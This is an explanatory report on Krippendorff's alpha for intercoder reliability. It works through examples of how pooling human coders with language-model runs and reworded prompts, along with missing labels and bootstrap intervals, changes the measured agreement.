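# Krippendorff's alpha with human and language-model coders, and the effect of prompt wording

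## Text coding by people and by language models

Krippendorff's alpha measures how far several coders agree when they label the same material, after allowing for the agreement expected by chance. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, published it in 1970 for content analysis, in which social researchers turn speeches, newspaper articles, broadcasts and similar material into data by classifying them. For most of the time since then, the coders were people. Researchers now also use large language models as coders and calculate alpha across people and models together. A model works from a written prompt, and rewording the prompt can change the labels. This makes it hard to tell how much a given value of alpha depends on the coding rules and how much on the way the prompt phrases them.

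### Units, labels and codebooks

Suppose a political scientist has collected 5,000 parliamentary speeches on climate policy and wants to know how often they frame climate change as a security threat. Each speech is a unit, meaning one item that receives a label, and the label here is yes or no. (The researcher could have taken the sentence as the unit, and would probably get a different picture, since a long speech on farm subsidies may contain a single remark about wars over water.)

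The question can be hard to answer for a real speech. Does a warning about floods count, or must there be talk of armed conflict? Does "energy security" count, when it usually means the supply of gas? What if the speaker quotes a general only to disagree? Researchers settle such questions in advance in a codebook, which contains definitions, rules for hard cases and usually some examples. No codebook covers every case, and some speeches remain ambiguous, so careful people who follow the same rules still disagree about them. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, add that a coder who returned to the same texts after a year would probably label some differently.

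Before relying on the labels, the researcher has several coders label the same sample and compares the results. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) sets conditions for this test. The coders must follow the same instructions and work independently, because two people who confer over a difficult speech will agree for reasons unrelated to the codebook. The sample should be random, or close to it, so that it doesn't contain too many easy speeches and too few hard ones. Another team should also be able to find similar coders elsewhere.

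Computer scientists mostly write "annotation" where content analysts write "coding", and Zupic (2026) uses "annotation" as an umbrella term for qualitative coding, labelling and text classification. This report uses all of these terms for the same activity.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which labelling the same units again, with other coders or at another time, gives the same labels. Hayes and Krippendorff distinguish three types of reliability, which are stability, reproducibility and accuracy. They regard reproducibility as the strongest type that is feasible to test, and researchers test it by comparing independent coders. Validity is the degree to which the labels capture the concept the researcher had in mind.

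High reliability does not guarantee validity. If a codebook's rule were "answer yes if the word *security* appears", any two coders could apply it with perfect agreement, but their labels would be useless for the research question. They would mark every speech about energy security and gas prices, and miss a speech warning that drought would drive armies to the border. A sensible codebook can also produce reliable but invalid labels if all the coders share a mistaken assumption, for instance that only members of the defence committee talk about threats. Invalid labels are easier to notice when coders split more or less at random over the speeches, because such labels cannot be measuring the concept.

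A reliability test can show that data are unfit for use, but data that pass still need separate evidence of validity. This can come from labels by experts whose judgement there is independent reason to trust.

### Why percentage agreement misleads

Hayes and Krippendorff consider percent agreement, the percentage of units to which two coders gave the same label, "flawed in nearly all important respects" as a measure of reliability. The main problem arises when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two coders, A and B, both label the same 100 speeches from each of two parliaments. Each coder finds the security frame in five speeches from the first parliament and in 50 from the second.

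| | Frame is rare | Frame is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders label yes | 0 | 45 |
| Both coders label no | 90 | 45 |
| Only A labels yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only B labels yes | 5 | 5 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |

The last row shows the agreement expected if the coders had assigned their labels at random, at the same overall rates. In the first parliament, with 5% yes and 95% no, both coders would choose yes for 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of speeches and no for 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, for a total of 90.5%. Their actual agreement of 90% was therefore slightly worse than chance, and they never agreed that a speech contained the frame. In the second parliament, the same 90% covers four-fifths of the distance between chance and perfect agreement, a difference that the percentages alone don't show.

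### From Scott's pi to Krippendorff's alpha

Researchers have proposed many corrections. Hayes and Krippendorff cite a 1988 count of 43 measures for nominal data (unordered categories) alone. Three are still very common. Scott's pi (1955) corrects percentage agreement for the chance agreement expected from both coders' pooled labels. In the table, it is −0.05 for the first parliament and 0.80 for the second. Cohen's kappa (1960) instead calculates chance agreement from each coder's own label frequencies. Fleiss' kappa (1971) allows more than two coders and, despite its name, generalises Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa.

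Cohen's kappa is higher than pi when two coders use a label at different rates, because unequal label frequencies lower the chance agreement that the formula subtracts. If coder A applies a lower threshold and finds the security frame in 40 speeches out of 100, while coder B finds it in only 20 of those 40, pi is 0.52 and kappa is 0.55. Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa for this reason, since a systematic difference between coders is the kind of unreliability that a researcher needs to find.

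All three coefficients are also limited to unordered categories. Alpha is more flexible because it is based on disagreement instead of agreement (it is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance). It accepts any number of coders and allows gaps, so a coder who skipped some speeches can still be included. It can also count some disagreements as larger than others, which matters when the labels form a scale. If the codebook distinguished "no threat", "threat mentioned" and "threat central to the speech", a disagreement between neighbouring labels would be milder than one between the two ends. For two coders and unordered categories, alpha approaches Scott's pi as the number of units grows.

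In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five coders rated newspaper articles on how an election challenger's prospects looked, from 0 (sure loser) to 3 (likely winner). Not every coder rated all 40 articles, so the data had 159 labels out of a possible 200. Treating the ratings as an ordered scale gave an alpha of 0.76, while treating them as unordered categories gave 0.48. The second value was lower because most disagreements were only one step wide, and the unordered version counted each of them as a complete disagreement.

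### How a model becomes a coder

Given a text, a language model calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, compare this to logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a few variables. They note that a language model instead uses thousands of internally computed features and has an outcome for every token in its vocabulary.

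To use a model as a coder, the researcher writes a prompt that describes the task and lists the permitted labels, then sends it to the model with one speech. The model generates a response, ideally just "yes" or "no", and the researcher's software stores it and moves on to the next speech. Models do not always keep to the format. In the running example of Fang and colleagues, which scores students' study goals from 0 to 2, a model might write "two" instead of "2" or include the score in a longer sentence. They recommend structured output, which forces every response into a fixed form.

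The researcher decides what the prompt contains, which may be the whole codebook or a single question. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, examined 50 measurement tasks that social scientists had given to language models. In 29 of them, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. Only four had prompts with detailed criteria for what to include and exclude. A prompt that only asked whether a speech frames climate change as a security threat would be typical. The model would have to code the floods, the gas supply and the quoted general using whatever associations it had acquired in training. It therefore makes sense to treat the model together with its prompt and settings as the coder, so the same model with two different prompts counts as two coders.

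### Why the same prompt can give two labels

The most important of those settings is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this choice as a weighted random draw. Suppose that for one speech the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. At temperature 1 the software draws with those probabilities, and two runs of the same prompt will give different labels 48% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.69 and 0.31. At temperature 0 the software takes the more likely token. Even at temperature 1, a speech for which "yes" has a probability of 0.99 would get conflicting labels in only about 2% of paired runs. Conflicting labels are therefore concentrated among speeches for which the model's probabilities are close together, which may or may not be the speeches that people find ambiguous.

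Temperature 0 should remove the variation altogether, but often it does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, documents this for models accessed online. The variation arises because computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the answer. In an extreme example from msuiche's *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A company that serves a model to many customers processes their requests in batches, and a change in batch size can change the order of the additions, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can swap the top two tokens when their scores are nearly equal, a mechanism that *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also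 describes.

In the company's test, which msuiche reports, 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs, all identical for the first 102 tokens. A label such as "yes" is much shorter than that, so this variation probably affects models that return only a label less than models that first write out their reasoning, because each additional token is another chance for a near-tie. Researchers can also fix the seed, the number that starts the random draw, but this does not control the batching. Fang and colleagues still recommend temperature 0 and a fixed seed, and warn that not every model offers both. Some recent commercial models do not accept a temperature setting.

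The practical effect can be small. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ran Gemma 4, a model that anyone can download, three times on a set of political advertisements and obtained scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 on F1, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect. The scores were nearly identical, but they were low enough to show that the model was often wrong. Similar scores also do not prove that each advertisement received the same label every time, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

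It is not settled whether people code more consistently than language models. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera discuss an earlier experiment in which Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeated the same coding tasks over several months. Most of the models varied more from round to round than crowd workers did, but a Llama model installed on the researchers' own machine varied less. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the experiment compared several models with a single pool of workers, and that several separately recruited pools might have looked less stable.

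### How common the practice is

By late 2025, coding text with language models was an established method, though still rare in the most prestigious journals. Bruns (2025), in *A New Literature Review of LLM Usage Patterns in Computational Communication Research*, reports on a review by Tariq Choucair and colleagues that found some 1,434 highly relevant articles using generative AI for content analysis. Their number began to rise quickly in 2023 and rose much further in 2024. Desai and colleagues collected 2,143 papers published in eight flagship social science journals between 2022 and late 2025. In 27 of them, researchers prompted a model to measure a social concept, and in 25 of those they used it to code data. Journals publish slowly, so these counts probably understate how much researchers were using the method by 2026.

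Surveys from 2026 show that many researchers use AI but provide little information about its use for text coding. In Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), 81% of 1,260 quantitative social scientists had used generative AI in their research, but the sample was not representative, and "coding" in that report means programming. Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 433 authors of sociology articles and found that about a third used generative AI every week, mainly for help with writing.

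In 22 of the 27 flagship papers, according to Desai and colleagues, researchers compared the model's labels with a reference, most often labels from people. They usually measured the match with percentage agreement or a measure of association such as a correlation. In the parliament where the security frame is rare, a model that answered "no" to every speech would have 95% agreement with either coder.

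## How alpha is calculated

In the parliament where the security frame is rare, a model that answers "no" to every speech has 95% agreement with a coder, but alpha for the two of them is −0.02. Alpha is this low because it compares the coders' disagreement with the disagreement that the same labels would produce if they had nothing to do with the speeches:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

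Observed disagreement is the average difference between labels that different coders gave to the same unit. Expected disagreement is the average difference between labels paired at random from the whole data set. If the coders never disagree, observed disagreement is 0 and alpha is 1. If they disagree as much as random pairs do, the ratio of observed to expected disagreement is 1 and alpha is 0. If they disagree more than random pairs do, alpha is negative, as with the model that always answers "no".

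### Two coders

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, starts with two coders, Meg and Owen, who label ten items 0 or 1.

| Items | Meg's label | Owen's label |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

The two coders disagree on items 1, 3, 6 and 9, so their percentage agreement is 60%. Krippendorff enters the labels in a data matrix, with one row per coder and one column per item. He then counts the pairs of labels within each item in a second table, the coincidence matrix. Each pair is counted twice, once in each order. Item 1, for example, adds one 0–1 pair and one 1–0 pair, and item 2 adds two 1–1 pairs.

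| | 0 | 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The totals are the counts of each label, 14 zeros and 6 ones out of 20. The matrix no longer shows which coder gave which label. This is deliberate, since Hayes and Krippendorff require a reliability measure to treat coders as interchangeable.

The two off-diagonal cells hold the mismatches, 8 out of 20, so observed disagreement is 0.400. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random without replacement from the 14 zeros and 6 ones will differ. The chance of drawing a zero and then a one is 14/20 × 6/19, and the chance of the reverse is the same, for a total of 168/380, or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.400/0.442 = 0.095. Meg and Owen's 60% agreement is barely better than the 56% expected from random pairs.

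When there are only two possible labels, the whole calculation fits on one line, where n is the number of labels and the mismatches are those in one off-diagonal cell:

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × mismatches ÷ (zeros × ones) = 1 − 19 × 4 ÷ (14 × 6) = 0.095

The 19 appears because nobody can draw the same slip twice. Scott's pi in effect puts the first slip back before the second draw, which lowers expected disagreement to 0.420 and gives a pi of 0.048. Cohen's kappa for Meg and Owen is 0.091, which happens to be close to alpha. Alpha and kappa are not mathematically equivalent, even for two coders, unordered categories and complete data, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, describes them as equivalent in that case. A larger sample does not make them equivalent either. For the two coders who found the security frame in 40 and 20 speeches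 out of 100, alpha is 0.53 and kappa is 0.55.

### Three or more coders

A unit with m labels contains m × (m − 1) ordered pairs, so two labels make two pairs, three make six, and four make 12. If every pair had full weight in the coincidence matrix, a speech with four labels would count six times as much as a speech with two, although it has only twice as many labels.

Krippendorff therefore divides the number of pairs from each unit by m − 1, the number of other labels each label is paired with. The speech with four labels then adds 12 ÷ 3 = 4 to the matrix and the speech with two adds 2 ÷ 1 = 2, so each label counts once. The cells can now contain fractions, but the row totals are still whole numbers of labels.

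The general formulas, with c and k standing for any two labels, are:

observed disagreement = sum of [ o(c,k) × d(c,k) ] ÷ n

expected disagreement = sum of [ n(c) × n(k) × d(c,k) ] ÷ [ n × (n − 1) ]

Here o(c,k) is the entry in the coincidence matrix for labels c and k, n(c) is the number of times label c occurs, and d(c,k) is the size of the difference between the two labels. For unordered categories, d(c,k) is 0 when the labels match and 1 when they differ. Both sums run over every cell of the matrix.

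### Three people and a model

Suppose three people, A, B and C, label each of ten speeches 1 if it contains the security frame and 0 if it doesn't. A model labels the same speeches twice, first with an original prompt and then with a reworded one.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
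| Person C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model, original prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model, reworded prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The human coders disagree only about units 4 and 5. In unit 4, A and B gave 1 and C gave 0, so four of the six ordered pairs are mismatches (A–C, B–C and the same two reversed). Dividing 4 by m − 1 = 2 gives 2. Unit 5, where only B gave 1, also contributes 2. Observed disagreement is therefore (2 + 2) ÷ 30 labels, or 0.133. The coders gave 12 ones and 18 zeros, so expected disagreement is 2 × 12 × 18 ÷ (30 × 29) = 0.497. Alpha is 1 − 0.133/0.497 = 0.73.

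With the original prompt, the model sides with the majority in both disputed units. Unit 4 now has three ones and a zero, which makes six mismatched pairs, and dividing by 3 gives 2, as before. Unit 5 also contributes 2. The total is still 4, but it is now divided by 40 labels instead of 30, so observed disagreement falls to 0.100. With 16 ones and 24 zeros, expected disagreement is 0.492, and pooled alpha rises to 0.80 even though the human coders' labels are the same.

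With the reworded prompt, the model gives unit 5 the same code as B. The four coders are then split two against two, which makes eight mismatched pairs and contributes 8 ÷ 3 = 2.67. The model also gives 1 to units 6 and 7, where all three people gave 0, and each of these units contributes 2. Pooled alpha drops to 0.58.

| | People only | With original prompt | With reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
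| Mismatches in unit 4, after dividing by m − 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unit 5 | 2 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Unit 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unit 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 8.67 |
| Number of labels | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Observed disagreement | 0.133 | 0.100 | 0.217 |
| Ones and zeros | 12 and 18 | 16 and 24 | 19 and 21 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.512 |
| Alpha | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

### How the share of each label affects alpha

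The reworded prompt changed expected disagreement as well as observed disagreement. The three additional labels of 1 brought the labels closer to an even split, which raised expected disagreement because random pairs disagree most often when labels are evenly split. This increase offset a small part of the fall in pooled alpha, which would have dropped to 0.56 instead of 0.58 if expected disagreement had stayed at 0.492.

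A prompt can also affect alpha through label shares alone. For example, two other prompts might each lead the model to contradict all three people on two units. With the first, the model follows the original labels except that it adds ones for units 6 and 7. With the second, it follows them except that it misses the frame in units 1 and 2. Observed disagreement is 0.200 for both. Pooled alpha is 0.61 with the first prompt, because the labels are nearly balanced (18 ones and 22 zeros), and 0.57 with the second, because there are only 14 ones to 26 zeros. A researcher who looked only at alpha might conclude that the people agreed slightly better with the model under the first prompt, but the number of disagreements is the same. The effect is larger when one label is rare.

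For the same reason, an alpha for a whole data set is not an average of the alphas for its parts. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) makes this point about an alpha for human experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper calculates alpha over 14 items and for each of three groups of items. Each group has its own distribution of labels and therefore its own expected disagreement.

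When every coder gives every unit the same label, observed and expected disagreement are both 0, so the formula requires dividing 0 by 0. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), two people and a model found no impolite responses in a set of interviews, and the results table lists 100% agreement next to "N/A" for alpha. Krippendorff (2006), in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units*, sets alpha to 0 in this situation, presumably because labels that never vary give no evidence that the coders could tell different units apart.

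### When the model gives no valid label

When a model refuses to answer or returns something outside the permitted labels, it has no valid label for that unit, and m falls by one. If only one label remains in a unit, that label is left out too, because there is no other label to pair it with. One of Krippendorff's examples has four coders, 12 units and 41 of 48 possible labels. The last unit has only one label, so the calculation uses the other 40.

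If the model with the reworded prompt returns "unclear" for unit 7 instead of 1, the three remaining labels in that unit are all 0. The total of the mismatches falls from 8.67 to 6.67, and the number of labels from 40 to 39, so observed disagreement is 0.171. With 18 ones and 21 zeros, expected disagreement is 2 × 18 × 21 ÷ (39 × 38) = 0.510. Alpha is 0.66, compared with 0.58 when the model gave a valid label that nobody else agreed with. If the invalid answer had been in unit 8, where the model agreed with the people, alpha would have fallen to 0.57.

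Missing labels have little effect on alpha if they are missing at random. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) deleted labels at random from three kinds of simulated data set. With half of the labels deleted, alpha was off by less than 1% on average. Fleiss' kappa, which requires the researcher to discard every incomplete unit, was off by more than 20%. However, a model's invalid answers are unlikely to be random. If a model tends to refuse or hedge on ambiguous texts, leaving those answers out removes the labels most likely to cause disagreement, which makes alpha too high.

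Researchers have tried other ways of handling the gaps. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated scoring of student responses, counts a missing model rating as the lowest possible score in its baseline analysis. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that models express, leaves out refusals and reports how many there were. A second analysis in that paper fills each gap with the item's most common answer. In the ten-unit example, both substitutions would put a 0 in unit 7, and alpha would be 0.67. Treating "unclear" as a third category instead gives 0.59.

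| Treatment of the invalid answer in unit 7 | Pooled alpha |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0.66 |
| Replace it with 0 | 0.67 |
| Count it as a separate category | 0.59 |

The separate category makes most sense if the model's failure to answer is a problem for the project, since each failure then counts as a disagreement with every person who answered. Whichever treatment researchers choose, readers need to know how many labels were missing and for which coder, because a single invalid answer out of 40 labels moved alpha by 0.08 here.

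### Nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The calculation so far treats two labels as either matching or not. For labels that form a scale, such as ratings from 1 to 5, alpha weights each disagreement by d(c,k), which Krippendorff calls the difference function. The table shows four versions of this function and their values for Krippendorff's 12-unit example. Not counting the lone label, the coders in that example used label 1 nine times, label 2 13 times, label 3 ten times, label 4 five times and label 5 three times.

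| Scale | Difference between labels c and k | 1 and 2 | 4 and 5 | 1 and 5 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal (unordered categories) | 0 if equal, otherwise 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.743 |
| Ordinal (ranks) | (labels from c to k, counting half of those at each end)² | 121 | 16 | 1,156 | 0.815 |
| Interval (equal steps) | (c − k)² | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.849 |
| Ratio (equal steps and a true zero) | ((c − k) ÷ (c + k))² | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.797 |

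Only the relative sizes of the ordinal differences affect alpha, because the same differences are used to calculate both observed and expected disagreement. The difference between ranks 1 and 2 is half of the nine labels at rank 1 plus half of the 13 at rank 2, which makes 11, squared to give 121. Ranks 4 and 5 contain fewer labels, so the difference between them is smaller.

Gwet, in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, criticises the ordinal function because its values depend on the sample and are hard to interpret. For example, a prompt that leads a model to use rank 2 more often would change the distance between ranks 1 and 3 for every coder. Gwet proposes fixed weights instead. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, a paper on an R package, lists the squared difference for ordinal data, assuming that neighbouring ranks are equally far apart. Two programs may therefore report different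 "ordinal" alphas for identical labels, so a paper should name the software or the function.

Interval alpha is one minus the ratio of the variance of labels within units to the variance of all labels, with corrections for sample size. In Krippendorff's example, the average squared difference is 0.43 within units and 2.87 between random pairs, which gives an alpha of 0.849. For the nominal version, the corresponding values are 0.20 and 0.78, which give an alpha of 0.743.

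The interval version is not always higher. Suppose a person rates ten posts for hostility from 1 to 5, using each rating twice, and a model matches the person's rating on eight of them. With one prompt, the model rates the other two posts 2 instead of 1 and 4 instead of 5. With another, it confuses the ends of the scale and rates them 5 instead of 1 and 1 instead of 5.

| | Two errors of one step | Two errors of four steps |
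|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Nominal alpha | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Interval alpha | 0.94 | 0.24 |

Nominal alpha does not distinguish the two prompts. Interval alpha reflects the serious errors the second one produces, but it makes the first look almost perfect, even though one rating in five was wrong. Which alpha to use depends on what the researcher will do with the ratings. Small errors do little harm if the analysis uses average hostility, but they matter a great deal if it counts the posts that received exactly 5.

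The choice between nominal and interval alpha also affects a real comparison between a model and expert labels. Fang and colleagues list all ten pairs of scores from an early test of their prompt for rating students' study goals from 0 to 2. The model matched the expert label three times and was one point too high seven times. The code in their guide calculates interval alpha, which was 0.222. Nominal alpha calculated from the same pairs is −0.14, which means agreement was worse than chance. After they revised the prompt repeatedly, interval alpha reached 0.894.

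### Confidence intervals

When the sample of units is small, alpha can depend heavily on a few of them. In Krippendorff's 12-unit example, the four coders gave unit 6 four different labels. When Hughes removed that unit, nominal alpha rose from 0.74 to 0.86. A confidence interval indicates how much alpha might vary across other samples of units from the same material.

Researchers mostly use the bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for alpha, because nobody has a formula for alpha's exact distribution. In the standard form, a program randomly draws as many units as the data contain, with replacement, so some units occur several times and others not at all. Each unit keeps all its labels. The program calculates alpha for this new sample and repeats the procedure 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the resulting values form the 95% confidence interval.

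For the three people and the model with the original prompt, this interval runs from about 0.44 to 1.00. It is wide because all the disagreement comes from units 4 and 5. About one resample in ten includes neither unit, which makes alpha 1, while other resamples include them five or six times.

To compare the two prompts, a researcher should calculate both alphas in each resample and take the difference, since the units and the people are the same. The prompts led to different labels only in units 5, 6 and 7, and about 2.8% of resamples (0.7 to the power of 10) contain none of these. The difference in those resamples is exactly zero, so the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. With only ten speeches, the fall from 0.80 to 0.58 could still depend on which ones the researcher picked.

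Krippendorff's own bootstrap draws pairs of labels instead of whole units and keeps expected disagreement at its original value. Hayes and Krippendorff applied a version of it to their ratings of 40 newspaper articles, where alpha was 0.76, and obtained an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The method also estimates the probability that the true alpha is below a required minimum. In their data, this probability was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for 0.80.

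These intervals are probably too narrow. In simulations with 100 units, Zapf and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals from Krippendorff's method contained the true alpha only about 60% of the time, and Hughes reports 74%. Pairs from the same unit are not independent, because they share a text and often a label. In Zapf and colleagues' simulations with 50 to 200 units, intervals from the standard bootstrap contained the true alpha close to 95% of the time. The problem affects widely used software that follows Hayes and Krippendorff, including their own program and the *K-Alpha Calculator*, a free web tool.

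With very few units, the standard bootstrap's intervals also miss the true value too often, as Hughes (2022) found in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* by simulating data sets of four to 16 units. Resamples of a small data set contain so many duplicates that they vary less than fresh samples would. Hughes proposes a jackknife, which leaves out one unit at a time, together with a slightly different estimate of alpha. For Krippendorff's 12 units, this gives an alpha of 0.756 with an interval from 0.23 to 0.95. Resampling units while holding expected disagreement fixed gave an interval from 0.46 to 1.00.

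The same simulations showed that alpha tends to be too low in small samples, especially with many coders and few units. The error reached nearly 10% with 16 units and four coders, and about 30% with four units and 16 coders. Adding repeated model runs as extra coders would therefore not make up for a shortage of texts.

*Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) uses another bootstrap for alphas that compare a model's labels across runs or prompts. It resamples individual labels, keeping each attached to its text. When every text has many labels, nearly all texts appear in every resample, so the resulting interval probably captures little of how alpha would vary with other texts.

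All of these intervals treat the coders as fixed. Gwet also calculated an interval for Krippendorff's 12 units that accounts for the choice of coders, and its lower limit was 0.31 rather than 0.42. A model with a reworded prompt is a different coder, so an interval based only on resampled units does not include the variation that another wording might cause, however many speeches the sample contains.

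## What alpha measures when some coders are models

When the model with the original prompt joined the three people who had labelled ten speeches, alpha rose from 0.73 to 0.80, although none of the people changed a label. Pooled alpha, a single alpha over all coders, also counts how well the model agrees with the people. If there are several models, or several runs of one model, it counts how well those agree with one another too. When every coder labels every unit, pooled observed disagreement is a weighted average over the kinds of pair:

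pooled observed disagreement = (human–human pairs × their average disagreement + human–model pairs × their average disagreement + model–model pairs × their average disagreement) ÷ number of pairs

Pairs of human coders disagree on 13.3% of the speeches on average. With the original prompt, the model disagrees with a human coder on only 6.7% on average, because its labels match the majority's on both disputed speeches. There are three human–human pairs and three human–model pairs, so pooled disagreement is the average of the two figures, 10%. With the reworded prompt, human–model disagreement is 30% and pooled disagreement is 21.7%.

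Expected disagreement does not split up in the same way, because its formula uses all the labels at once. Pooled alpha is therefore only roughly an average of the alphas for each kind of pair.

### Several runs of one prompt

Suppose the researcher runs the original prompt five times, gets identical labels each time and enters every run as a coder. There are now eight coders and 28 pairs, only three of which consist of two humans.

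| | Original prompt, one run | Original prompt, five runs | Reworded prompt, one run | Reworded prompt, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human–human pairs (disagreement) | 3 (0.133) | 3 (0.133) | 3 (0.133) | 3 (0.133) |
| Human–model pairs (disagreement) | 3 (0.067) | 15 (0.067) | 3 (0.300) | 15 (0.300) |
| Model–model pairs (disagreement) | none | 10 (0) | none | 10 (0) |
| Pooled observed disagreement | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.217 | 0.175 |
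| Expected disagreement | 0.492 | 0.486 | 0.512 | 0.491 |
| Pooled alpha | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Pooled alpha rises from 0.80 to 0.90, although agreement among the people, and between the people and the model, has not improved. The increase occurs because ten of the pairs now compare the model with itself, while human–human pairs have fallen from half of the total to about a tenth.

Repeated runs would also raise pooled alpha for the reworded prompt, to 0.74 with ten runs and 0.84 with 20. Both values are higher than the 0.73 for the three people alone, even though the model's labels still differ from all three people's on speeches 6 and 7. As identical runs are added, pooled alpha approaches 1 for any prompt that leads the model to use more than one label.

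A researcher can avoid this by entering each combination of model and prompt only once, for example with its most common label across runs, and reporting the agreement between repeated runs separately.

### Whether another run is another coder

One of Hayes and Krippendorff's conditions for a reliability test is that the labels come from different observers. The duplicates fail this condition because a second run of the model is the same observer again. The second run does follow the same instructions, and if each request starts a new conversation, it is independent in the sense that the model does not see its earlier answers.

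If person A labelled the speeches again a month later, A would still be one coder in the data, and agreement between the two rounds would show stability, not reproducibility. Zhao (2026), in *Annotation Agreement in the LLM Era*, a university lecture, likewise treats repeated runs of a model as a test–retest check. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, call agreement between such runs within-configuration reliability and distinguish it from reliability across prompts and across models.

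*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), an influential early comparison, did not make this distinction. It compared labels from ChatGPT, crowd workers and trained political science students for 6,183 tweets and news articles, on tasks that included topic, stance and framing. For each group it reported the percentage agreement between two coders and called this intercoder agreement.

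| Coders compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two different crowd workers | 56% |
| Two different trained students | 79% |
| Two runs of ChatGPT at temperature 1 | 91% |
| Two runs of ChatGPT at temperature 0.2 | 97% |

Gilardi and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT's intercoder agreement exceeded that of both human groups on every task. But the human figures measure agreement between different coders, while ChatGPT's measure agreement between its own repeated runs. Lowering the temperature raised ChatGPT's figure by six points with the same codebook and texts. The reworded prompt in the ten-speech example would get a perfect score on this measure.

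Their accuracy result is more reliable because ChatGPT and the crowd workers were both compared with the same labels, which came from trained students. ChatGPT matched those labels about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers did. However, the comparison left out every text on which the two students disagreed, about a fifth on average and presumably the more ambiguous ones. ChatGPT's consistency also did not guarantee that it matched the students. When it had to choose between two labels for whether tweets from January 2023 were relevant to content moderation, it gave the students' label only 59% of the time.

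### Whether another prompt or another model is another coder

Zhao advises treating each prompt variant as a different annotator. That works for record-keeping, but a second prompt doesn't clearly meet Hayes and Krippendorff's conditions, because the prompt is the model's instructions. If two prompts contain the same codebook and differ only in phrasing, the instructions are arguably common, as when a supervisor explains one codebook to two assistants in slightly different words. Disagreement between such prompts is real unreliability, since another team could easily have chosen the other phrasing.

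If one prompt contains an extra rule, the two prompts no longer give the same instructions. In a five-item classroom demonstration by Zhao, the second prompt added a passage telling the model to watch for sarcasm and label the likely intent. Two of the five labels changed, and alpha for the two prompts, calculated from the labels on the slides, is 0.45. That value mostly reflects a difference between two codebooks.

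Differently worded prompts with the same content share a model and everything it has learned about the concept. Disagreement between them therefore reveals a problem, but agreement is weak evidence that a different reader would choose the same labels. In the ten-speech example, alpha between the original and the reworded prompt is 0.42. Entering both as coders beside the three people gives a pooled alpha of 0.64, the same as five runs of the reworded prompt alone. Someone who saw only the 0.64 could not tell whether the model changes its labels with the phrasing or never changes them.

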